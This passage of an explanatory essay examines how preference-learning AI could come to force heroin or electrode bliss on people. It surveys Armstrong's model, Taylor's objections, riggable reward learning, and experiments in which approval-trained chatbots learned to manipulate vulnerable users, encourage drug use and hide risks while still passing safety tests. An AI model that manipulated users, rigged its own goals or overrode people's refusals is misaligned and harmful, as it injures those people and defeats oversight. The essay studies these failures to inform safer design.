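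Allowing for human mistakes delays this result but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the AI expects people to take their best action 80 per cent of the time and each of the other four 5 per cent of the time. It gives the compound function a starting probability of only 0.001 and assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Each time it learns about one person who was forced to take heroin and one who was not, the odds of the compound function relative to a mild dislike of heroin rise 16-fold. The AI still refrains after two such pairs, but after three it is about 90 per cent sure of the compound function and forces people to take heroin.

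Armstrong blames the AI's model of human rationality. Being forced to take heroin overwrites what a person wants, so she would seek more whatever she had preferred before. An AI that knew this would learn nothing from her seeking it, and its remaining evidence would be that people avoid heroin when nobody forces it on them. But in this model, learning to predict people better makes the AI behave worse. It can't discover by watching people that her behaviour is misleading evidence, because a sufficiently complicated utility function makes any behaviour look rational.

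The AI treats people's preferences as a historical fact that it can't alter, and believes it has learned what they are, so it isn't trying to change them. But to anyone with the correct model of human rationality, it would look as if the AI were manipulating people into wanting something easy to provide.

### Taylor's objections

Jessica Taylor, whose conversation with Armstrong had prompted the post, argued in the comments that the model does not clearly predict this outcome. Subtracting 1,000 from every result that follows forced heroin turns the compound function that fits the evidence into a new one. A person with the new function would behave in exactly the same way, because the AI has already decided whether to use force by the time she acts, and lowering all her remaining options by the same amount doesn't change which is best. But under the new function, forcing heroin on her scores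 −998 instead of 2.

The AI cannot tell from her behaviour which function is correct, so its decision depends on its prior. If it gave each function a probability of one half, forcing would be worth −498 and it would refrain. With Armstrong's numbers, subtracting more than 1 would change the decision. Only one function fits the evidence in the original model because Armstrong did not include the shifted versions.

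Armstrong agreed that utility functions need to be on a common scale before they are compared, and asked whether the same procedure could adjust the two halves of a compound function. Taylor suggested looking at what the person tries to bring about. Suppose a van always arrives when the AI is about to administer heroin. A rational person who would be better off with the forced heroin would try to make the van come, and one for whom it scored −998 would try to keep it away. If the person did neither, the AI should conclude that both outcomes are about equally good for her, and it would have no reason to prefer force.

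This reply is stronger for bliss than in Armstrong's model, where the person acts only after the AI has decided. Real people could hide from an AI that was installing electrodes, protest, or try to switch it off. A rational person would do these things only if she expected to be worse off with the electrodes, so her resistance is evidence about how well off she would be with them, which her later craving does not settle.

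Taylor also asked why a frantic search for heroin should show how good it is to have the drug rather than how bad it is to be without it. A person who scores 10 with heroin and 0 without it has the same reason to search as one who scores 0 with it and −10 without it. Forcing heroin on someone for the first time would help in the first case and create a new problem in the second. Armstrong called this a good point and explained that he had originally designed the model around reward signals, with the strength of a person's later behaviour indicating the size of the reward.

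Taylor and Armstrong did not settle whether the AI makes preferences "easier to satisfy". Taylor pointed out that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, and the AI might still give them the drug because they sought it so strongly. An AI that aimed only to satisfy preferences would instead make people want something that was already true, such as for light to travel faster than 100 metres per second. Armstrong replied that replacing a person's preferences about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin does make that person easier to satisfy.

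He added that heroin was only the first step towards wireheading people. The AI could next offer an addict another dose for agreeing that her true reward function was whichever one it named. If it assumed that she was rational and that the dose hardly mattered in the long run, it would believe her. But an agent that recognised the dose could be a bribe would discount her answer, just as Russell's agent learns nothing from a button press that it has forced. Taylor predicted that a precise version of this argument would have a visible flaw, but the exchange ended without a precise version.

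The objections show that the AI wouldn't necessarily use force, since the scores of 2 and 1 depend on which functions Armstrong included and how he scaled them. But the error in the rationality model remains. An agent that makes this error might force bliss on people or leave them alone, depending on its prior, and watching more addicts would not correct the error. Armstrong later argued more generally in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so an agent needs "bridging assumptions" that tell it how to update on what people do. For example, it might assume that nothing people do under the influence of the electrodes counts as evidence in favour of the electrodes.

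### When the agent misreads what people do

Behaviour can also mislead an agent when nobody's preferences have changed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an assistance agent and a person who move together between two states, pictured here as rooms. The agent can take them to either room, or wait and let the person act. She prefers room 1. Whenever they are in room 2, she tries to leave but succeeds only half the time. A fault in the agent's senses makes it see her trying to stay.

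Either she wants to leave room 2 and the agent's senses are faulty there, or she wants to stay and its senses are fine. Both explanations predict that she will appear to try to stay and will end up in room 1 half the time. If the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that its senses work, it will remain 90 per cent sure however long it watches. It therefore concludes that she prefers room 2 and keeps her there permanently. Watching her in room 1 doesn't help, because nothing she does there affects whether she goes to room 2.

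In the heroin model, by contrast, the AI correctly sees that the person is seeking heroin but is wrong about why. A better camera would solve the problem in room 2 but not this one. Everitt and colleagues are also mainly concerned with a machine whose own evidence is false, rather than one that drugs people. They use their example to rebut the claim that an assistance agent is safe from wireheading itself because it uses observations only as evidence. Such an agent can still end up in a state where all its evidence is misleading, and then choose to stay there.

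Both cases rely on evidence from inside the state being judged. The agent learns about room 2 only from inside room 2, and the heroin model's case for force rests on how people behave after taking the drug. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can overcome faulty senses if it can check the value of each state from somewhere else. It needs either one vantage point that is certain to be reliable, or more than twice as many vantage points as could be faulty. If up to two might be faulty, five are enough, because at least three will agree on the truth.

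An agent that followed this advice would judge bliss partly from the behaviour of people without electrodes, from novels and from supervisors' careful evaluations. Everitt and colleagues expect stories and supervisors to provide enough cross-checks in realistic conditions, but they are less confident about an agent that only watches behaviour. Their proof covers faulty senses and assumes every reliable source is exactly right. But people's judgements of permanent bliss might all contain the same mistake, just as the hundred refusals of heroin could all have had the same cause.

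When cross-checking isn't possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent choose at random among all the options that look good enough, rather than take the best-looking one. They tested this on a small grid with one square that appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on that square and earned a true average reward of about 0.01. The randomizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on where the threshold was set. The method works when good options greatly outnumber misleading ones. It would make forced bliss less likely, but an agent able to impose permanent bliss on everyone could still do so with a single choice.

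### Learning that the agent cannot steer

An agent that learns its goal while acting on it may also have a reason to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. The child can get a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor", because becoming a doctor is harder. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will ask the mother, even if asking her reduced the reward by 1, because 9 is still more than 1.

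Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable, because the child is choosing a goal instead of discovering one. An agent that accepted a woman's latest answer as final could likewise choose its goal, by installing the bliss electrodes before asking whether she wants them. If it asked her first, she would say no, and it would have to pursue the difficult goal of giving her a good ordinary life. Once the electrodes were in, she would say yes, and its goal would be easy.

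A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change, on average, which goal it will learn. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But an agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as White or Black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that its goal will be for the other side to win. The chance of each goal stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

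The strongest condition is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one reveals what both think. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default course. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were instead told to pursue what that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

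Under this repair, the agent would serve the preferences a person would have had if the agent had never been switched on, so her enthusiasm after the bliss operation would be irrelevant. The repair also works in the heroin model, because the AI would consider only how people behave when it does not force the drug on them. Merely treating preferences as fixed would not help, since Armstrong's heroin-forcing AI already does that.

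Armstrong and colleagues compared ordinary agents with repaired ones in a grid version of the career example, where each step cost 0.1 and the repaired agent's goal was whatever the mother would say:

- When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, and only then collected the money. It earned 9.5, while the repaired agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9.
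- When both would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking either of them and took the banker's money. By its own reckoning this was worth 4.9, because it still counted both careers as equally likely. Measured by the mother's answer, it earned −0.1, compared with 0.9 for the repaired agent.
- When the answers were random and independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but earned an average of 2.45 by the mother's standard, and the repaired agent earned 5.0.

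The second result is a problem for the claim that an uncertain agent will ask first. An agent with a riggable learning process might avoid asking a woman about bliss because it knew she would refuse. However, the experiments don't show that the mother is right, because Armstrong and colleagues defined the correct goal by the repaired agent's default course, so that agent was bound to have it.

For a real agent, too, someone would have to choose a default course and define in advance what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to rig that process. Designers must therefore choose between a process the agent cannot steer and one people can still correct.

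### Which preferences should count?

The assistance game gives each person a single θ that never changes, so it cannot represent someone who refuses electrodes today and begs to keep them next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, lets preferences change over time and lets the AI's actions change them. It assumes that the AI already knows what the person prefers at each stage and how those preferences develop, so any remaining difficulty is not due to uncertainty.

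Suppose a woman scores a year on the electrodes at −100 and a year without them at 0. After her first year on them, she scores each further year at +100 and a year without them still at 0. The agent plans for ten years. Leaving her alone is worth 0 whichever of her views counts, but the value of wireheading her depends on which of the eight possible goals in the paper the agent adopts:

| Whose judgement counts | Value of ten years on the electrodes | Main cost of the rule |
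|---|---|---|
| Hers in each year as it passes | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 | Rewards the agent for changing her mind |
| Hers at the end | +1,000 | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Hers at the start | −1,000 | Ties her to views she might outgrow |
| Hers as it would have developed without the AI | −1,000 | Ignores any improvement in her views that the AI could bring about |
| Hers in each year, but the agent must not change how her views develop | Not allowed | May rule out almost all help |
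| Hers now, looking only one year ahead | −100 for the first year | Misses harms and benefits that come later |
| That of one privileged version of her, such as what she would want on reflection | Depends on the version | Someone must decide which version is right |
| Every version of her that could come about, each with a veto | Vetoed | Often permits only doing nothing |

Five of the eight rules protect her in this example, and two recommend forced bliss. Carroll and colleagues compare one of those two, the year-by-year rule, to recommender systems that maximize clicks over time. They compare the other, the judgement at the end, to the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, where people rate responses after seeing them.

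Under the year-by-year rule, using the electrodes gives the same total reward over two years as not using them, and more over longer periods, so an agent that plans for three or more years will use them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed person can reach a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, an agent that plans far enough ahead will change her. Permanent bliss meets this condition almost by definition.

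An agent that judges by a woman's initial preferences protects her if she refuses bliss at the start, but not if she accepts and later regrets it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. It would likewise keep a woman in bliss if she had eagerly agreed to it but wanted to leave a month later. If someone else had installed the electrodes before the agent started work, her initial preference would be to keep them.

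Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the veto rule. The agent may act only if every possible version of the person would consider its plan at least as good as doing nothing. It then picks a plan that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. This rules out forced bliss as long as the ordinary self of the woman with the electrodes counts them as a loss. But it would also rule out many things that people are glad of afterwards. A child who hates the first year of reading lessons and values them from then on could have the same scores as the woman. Most people would approve of the lessons, so we can't tell from the scores alone which changes of preference are legitimate.

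Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model could also include people's preferences about how their preferences change. The woman could then object to being altered by electrodes, separately from how she rates each year. Under the year-by-year rule, her objection would have to be worth more than 800 to stop a ten-year plan, and more than 4,800 to stop a 50-year one. To protect her from a plan of any length, the objection would have to work as a veto or grow with the number of years. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of which version of the friend to serve.

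### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Experiments with language models provide some evidence that a machine can learn to exploit changeable reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small chatbot that had already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, played by other language models. In therapy-style conversations, some users wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence and rewarded the chatbot for agreeing, and within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them to do so.

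In another setting, closer to the heroin model, a user unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, asked the chatbot for advice. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, because they programmed the harmful choice to feel good.

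In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, while it treated the rest appropriately. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about these experiments, Carroll (2024) gives the example of Pedro, a simulated user whose stored profile mentions a meth addiction. The profiles of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which may have made them easier to identify than real vulnerable people would be.

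Training rewarded these chatbots for the thumbs-up itself, so they are not assistance agents. An assistance agent could discount a thumbs-up from a user who had become dependent on the agent, but only if its rationality model allowed for dependence. Otherwise, it might conclude from Pedro's approval that he was better off taking meth.

Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to remove. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A check on typical users could also miss the problem if only one user in 50 received the harmful advice.

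## Can the agent tell a preference from a mistake?

Suppose the agent ignores everything people do once they are in bliss and relies only on what they did before. A woman who has never had electrodes turns down a machine that would give her safe, permanent bliss. At least three explanations fit her refusal:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|
| A real life | Well | Leaving her alone |
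| Pleasure | Badly, because the machine frightens her | Implanting the electrodes |
| Suffering | Well | Hurting her |

If all three predict her refusal equally well, the agent learns nothing from it or from any further refusals. Her refusal is no evidence against the idea that she wants to suffer, even though most people would dismiss that idea.

### Why behaviour does not settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

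p(R) = π

The agent can observe only the human's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner p that ignores the reward function and always produces π, so p(R) = π for every R.

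An agent that considers every possible planner therefore can't rule out any preferences. Someone who has spent her life avoiding pain might want only pain and be very bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be. They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the agent does, it can't rule out preferences under which its loss would be at least half the worst possible.

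Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. If the person is rational, the agent can resolve the ambiguities that matter by observing her in enough different situations. But if it doesn't know how rational she is, it may never resolve them.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

An agent might avoid this problem by dismissing far-fetched planners. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three very simple explanations that fit any behaviour:

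- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Every action in π scores 1, every other action scores 0, and she always takes the action with the highest score.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does. Every action in π scores −1, every other action scores 0, and she always takes the action with the lowest score.

No explanation that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than these three. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, and the instruction to do so is short, so the explanation must contain about as much information as π does. Each of the three consists of π and only a few extra lines of code.

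A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to quantify every bias of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

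Suppose π takes 1,000 bits to describe, each of the three simple explanations takes 1,010, and a sensible one takes 1,200. If the agent halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit, it will consider each simple explanation 2^190 times as likely as the sensible one.

The simple explanations may do less harm than these odds suggest. Under each of them, the woman gets the same score at every step with or without the electrodes, because she always does what π has her do. An agent that averages over explanations would therefore base its decision on the others. But simplicity doesn't help it choose among those either. Armstrong and Mindermann take a sensible explanation and reverse both halves, so that she wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it backwards. The two reversals cancel out:

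(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed explanation differs in length from the original by only a few bits, so favoring simpler explanations can't reliably distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite. If the agent considered the two equally likely, their values would cancel out, and it would have no basis for choosing between forced bliss and leaving her alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has them. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact negatives of each other.

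If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she had estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. To learn this about a person, the agent would have to know what her brain states represent. It could instead watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret such behaviour rely on many assumptions about what others want and how they think.

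The simplicity result depends partly on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation has the code "0". Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, but their argument holds for any language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

### What Russell accepts

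In *Human Compatible*, Russell agrees that a machine can't assume people's actions show what they want. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and in some cases AlphaGo could detect this. Russell says it would be wrong to infer that Lee wanted to lose, because he was trying to win but couldn't calculate far enough ahead. To infer this, a machine needs some information about how he thinks. On Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, his whole career would also be consistent with always wanting to lose and being exceptionally bad at choosing moves that would make him lose.

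Emotions make the problem harder. If Harriet, the human in many of Russell's examples, slaps ten-year-old Alice in anger, Harriet's robot should usually attribute this to a loss of self-control, not to a wish to hurt the child. But if Harriet is angry because Alice won't do her homework, the anger shows how much Harriet wants Alice to do well. Likewise, if a woman refuses bliss out of fear, the fear could be distorting her judgement or revealing what she cares about.

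Russell also discusses an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In one trial, people put a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, the great majority chose the longer one. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and mostly ignore how long it lasted.

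Suppose the discomfort is 8 per second in the colder water and 7 in the slightly warmer water. The total discomfort is then 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. But if people judge a trial in memory by the average of its worst and last moments, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 7.5, so they remember the long trial as less bad.

An agent could draw opposite conclusions about bliss from this choice. If people made a mistake, they are poor judges even of simple experiences they have just had, and the agent has a reason to discount their refusals of bliss. If they chose what they preferred, they don't simply want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, which counts against the idea that permanent bliss would be best for them. Kahneman called the choice a mistake, but he also wrote that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want.

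Russell thinks people are entitled to such preferences. Someone may prefer five moments with pleasure levels of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five at a steady 10, though the steady sequence has the higher total. If Harriet has tried both Coke and Pepsi and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd, he thinks, to make her drink Coke because a device had recorded slightly more pleasure from it. This is a good reason not to equate preferences with measured pleasure, but it is weaker when someone hasn't tried both options.

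### From durian to forced bliss

Russell's example of an untried option is durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others compare to sewage. Harriet may be so sure she would hate durian that she avoids it, then love it when someone slips some into her fruit salad. A machine could predict her reaction before she tastes it. Russell's robot detects a genetic predisposition to hate durian, but it could presumably also detect one to love it.

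The same reasoning could lead an agent to override a refusal of bliss. Nobody has tried permanent bliss, so everyone who refuses it is guessing. Russell says that prejudice and fear of the unknown, among other things, mislead people about what they would like. On the earlier figures, an agent that is 90 per cent sure a woman wants bliss will stop asking her if it expects her answer to be wrong more than 18 per cent of the time. If it found that people misjudge foods they haven't tried 25 per cent of the time, it might assume that they misjudge bliss at least as often and implant the electrodes without asking.

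Russell does not draw this conclusion, and suggests that a tactful robot could alert Harriet when her opinion rests on little experience and leave the decision to her. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an agent can serve people's preferences better by taking control. Suppose a woman's own choices would score 70 out of 100 by her standards, and perfect choices would score 90. An agent that could alter her brain so that she always chose perfectly would gain 20 points, even if it already understood her preferences exactly. They call this the darker side of the finding by Milli and colleagues that the best robot sometimes disobeys. They admit that their model leaves out mental integrity and self-determination, which might matter more to her than the 20 points.

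Russell's book also contains a reason to treat durian and electrodes differently. He distinguishes between a preference update, in which a person learns more about what she already prefers, and a preference change, which has some other cause, in extreme cases perhaps drugs or brain surgery. Eating durian leaves Harriet's sense of taste as it was, so by enjoying it she learns something about her existing preferences, whereas electrodes act on the brain she uses to judge them. But in both cases she refuses beforehand and approves afterwards, so the agent can't tell an update from a change by comparing her two answers. It needs an assumption about which influences on her brain make her later judgement unreliable.

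### Can machines learn how people go wrong?

People infer one another's preferences all the time, even from behavior that includes mistakes, so it must be possible. Russell suggests that they do it by using their own minds as models. A child can reason that if she wanted something, she would act as her mother is acting, so her mother must want it. Machines can't simulate people this way, and Russell doubts that they will have a complete model of human thinking soon.

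Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make these judgements and often agree on them. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people did not learn these from observation alone. But people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which answer to a well-known decision puzzle was rational. Some people in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

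A machine could learn these assumptions by studying how people talk about each other's mistakes. But someone would still have to decide that the machine should treat such talk as evidence of what people want. People's judgements about bliss are also unusually unstable, as the experience-machine surveys show.

Researchers have tried to build knowledge of human error into inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches: adding biases to the model of human behaviour by hand, and learning the model from data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) took the first approach with a program that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, infers people's preferences at the same time as specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and overvaluing immediate rewards.

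Suppose a woman chooses £50 today over £100 next week, but £100 in five weeks over £50 in four. Someone who discounted each week of delay at the same rate would take the earlier sum both times or the later sum both times. The agent can explain her choices by assuming that she divides each sum by 1 plus twice the number of weeks she must wait. The £50 is then worth 50 today and the £100 next week about 33, whereas the £50 in four weeks is worth about 5.6 and the £100 in five weeks about 9.1. The agent has learned how her impatience works, but it can't tell from her choices whether the impatience is a mistake. It has to assume so, because she would choose the same way if she really did care that much more about today.

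The second approach is to have the machine learn the biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to infer them from people's behaviour across similar tasks. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Other methods, reviewed in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), study people in tasks where the researchers already know the goal. One estimates how skilled drivers are by assuming that they don't want to hit obstacles. To learn how people misjudge permanent bliss with these methods, an agent would already have to know some people's real preferences about it.

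The agent could still gather indirect evidence from a person's other choices. If a woman who refuses bliss also refuses everything else unfamiliar, and is usually glad when she finally tries it, fear becomes a better explanation of her refusal. It becomes a worse one if she is adventurous about everything else. This comparison works only if the agent assumes her fear affects all these choices in much the same way and her later gladness is a good guide to what she wanted.

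Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions like these, combined with data, will be enough. For the woman at the start of this section, a designer might assume that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. She would then be refusing either because she wants a real life or because she wants pleasure but is afraid. The designer might also assume that fear misleads people less when they are calm and well informed. Suppose that in that state she would refuse with probability 0.9 if she wants a real life and 0.3 if she wants pleasure. Her refusal would then triple the odds that she wants a real life. If the designer instead assumed that nobody can judge bliss without trying it, the agent might set both probabilities at 0.9 and learn nothing from her refusal.

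No data can show which designer is right. Alexander makes a similar point on Astral Codex Ten, using the post he was writing as an example. He had rewritten it several times, frowning and sometimes cursing, and asks whether his "revealed preference" was to write and delete articles. Readers know that he wanted a good article because they share his assumptions about writing, but a designer has to give a machine a rule that leads to the same answer.

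### How much do small errors in the model matter?

Even with reasonable assumptions, the agent's model of human rationality will be slightly wrong, and the kind of error matters. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested what happens when a robot assumes that everyone is noisily rational. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see the one at the top. The robot concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In their simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Hong and colleagues report that the same work found a robot can learn even more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one if it knows how she is irrational.

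Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard behavioural models are not robust to errors about how heavily a person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world. *Supervised Reward Inference* calls inverse reinforcement learning "highly brittle", citing Hong and colleagues, who are themselves more hopeful.

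Hong and colleagues prove that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, the robot's model of their behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to an error in the inferred preferences of more than half the maximum on the paper's scale. They prove this by constructing a person who is biased at exactly the actions the robot happens to have observed, which they consider unlikely in practice.

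Their hopeful result requires behaviour to change smoothly with preferences, so that, for instance, making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. In that case:

expected squared error in preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behaviour model

The number c measures how clearly behaviour distinguishes different sets of preferences. If the error in the behaviour model is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the expected squared error in preferences is at most 0.04. If c is 0.01 instead, the limit rises to 2. Improving the model still lowers the limit, but when very different preferences lead to almost the same behaviour, as with refusals of heroin, the limit may be too high to be useful.

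Long time horizons also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the robot's estimate of a person's discount factor is 0.01 too low. Under the formula that Hong and colleagues derive for short-sightedness, the limit on the error in the behaviour model is about 55 times as high when the true factor is 0.99 as when it is 0.90. The actual error may be far below the limit, but the robot has less assurance about people who care about the distant future. This matters for wireheading because a choice of permanent bliss affects a whole lifetime.

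In tests with simulated biases, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in a robot's model of human behaviour led to small errors in the preferences it inferred. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about guiding a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. Its estimate steadily improved as its model shifted from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played.

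This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and already knew that the players wanted to land there. An agent considering whether to give people bliss doesn't know what kind of thing they are aiming for. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single correct reward function, so they don't address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

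*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to make the rationality model more precise for chatbots that learn from human ratings. Earlier methods adjust β, the parameter for how reliably people choose well, for each rater or for the difficulty of the task. The 2026 paper treats bias as dependent on the context and the particular response. An agent that did this might trust a woman's views on surgery more than her predictions about bliss. That would be more realistic than using a single β for everything she says, but it could also give the agent a reason to ignore her refusal to be wireheaded.

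A modest error can change what the agent does. In the earlier example of the safe pleasure machine, bliss was worth +1,000 if the woman wanted only pleasure and −100 if she did not, and two independent refusals were enough to make the agent leave her alone. That calculation assumed that someone who wanted only pleasure would refuse 20 per cent of the time. If the agent puts this figure at 30 per cent, the same two refusals leave it with a probability of about 12 per cent that she wants only pleasure. Implanting the electrodes then has an expected value of about +36, so the agent implants them.

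## How much depends on the agent's starting assumptions about what people might want?

Even an agent that knew exactly how people make mistakes could choose only among the preferences its designers had allowed for. The designers assume that people's preferences take the form of a utility function. Before the agent sees any evidence, they also decide which utility functions it will consider and how to weigh an outcome under one against an outcome under another. Any of these decisions can determine whether the agent forces bliss on people.

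### A preference the agent cannot consider

If a preference has a prior of zero, Bayes' rule leaves its posterior at zero too, whatever people do.

Suppose an agent is trying to learn why a woman climbs mountains. She wants to reach the summit by her own effort, but the agent's designers assumed that people want only pleasure. The agent therefore considers three possible motives, the pleasures of calm, praise and excitement, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Every weekend she turns down a free helicopter ride to the summit and climbs instead. The agent expects her to do this 10 per cent of the time if she wants calm, 20 per cent if she wants praise and 40 per cent if she wants excitement.

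After ten weekends, the agent is about 99.9 per cent sure that she wants excitement. But if she did, the probability of ten climbs in a row would be only about 1 in 9,500. If she wanted achievement, and so climbed 95 per cent of the time, it would be about 60 per cent. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses on the agent's list, which doesn't include achievement, so the agent becomes confident in whichever of its three wrong hypotheses best fits her behaviour.

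Now the agent considers giving her electrodes that would provide more excitement than any mountain, along with calm and a sense of being admired. All three of its hypotheses imply that she would be better off with the electrodes. Asking her first wouldn't make up for the bad prior, as it often can, because the agent can only interpret "no" as a mistake.

The agent could discover the problem by checking how well its best hypothesis predicts her behaviour, as well as comparing it with the others. It expected about four climbs and saw ten. It might try to explain the difference by lowering β, its estimate of how reliably she chooses what she wants. But even if she chose at random between climbing and flying, the chance of ten climbs in a row would be only about 1 in 1,000. Her choices are too consistent to be noise, which suggests that the list of hypotheses leaves something out.

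These two explanations call for opposite responses. If her choices are noise, the agent should give little weight to her refusal of the electrodes. If the agent is missing her real reason, it should trust her refusal more than its own estimate. Milli and colleagues tested a safeguard based on the second explanation. Under it, a robot stays obedient while it often disagrees with its orders.

Checks of this kind fail if a wrong hypothesis predicts behaviour well. Sotala describes meeting someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who had believed until a rather late age that crying was a social strategy for getting sympathy. This person was successful and even charismatic despite this, and recognised the mistake only when a romantic partner was crying in their arms. An agent might likewise predict everything people do for their friends while believing that people value friends only for the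 pleasant feelings they cause.

### Giving every preference some probability

Russell's remedy in *Human Compatible* is to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. If the agent had started with a probability of one in a million that the climber wanted achievement, that hypothesis would have become more probable than excitement after 15 weekends. But after ten weekends the agent would still have been about 98 per cent sure that she wanted excitement. The remedy ensures that evidence can eventually correct the agent, provided that people with different preferences behave differently, but the agent may still act before it has that evidence.

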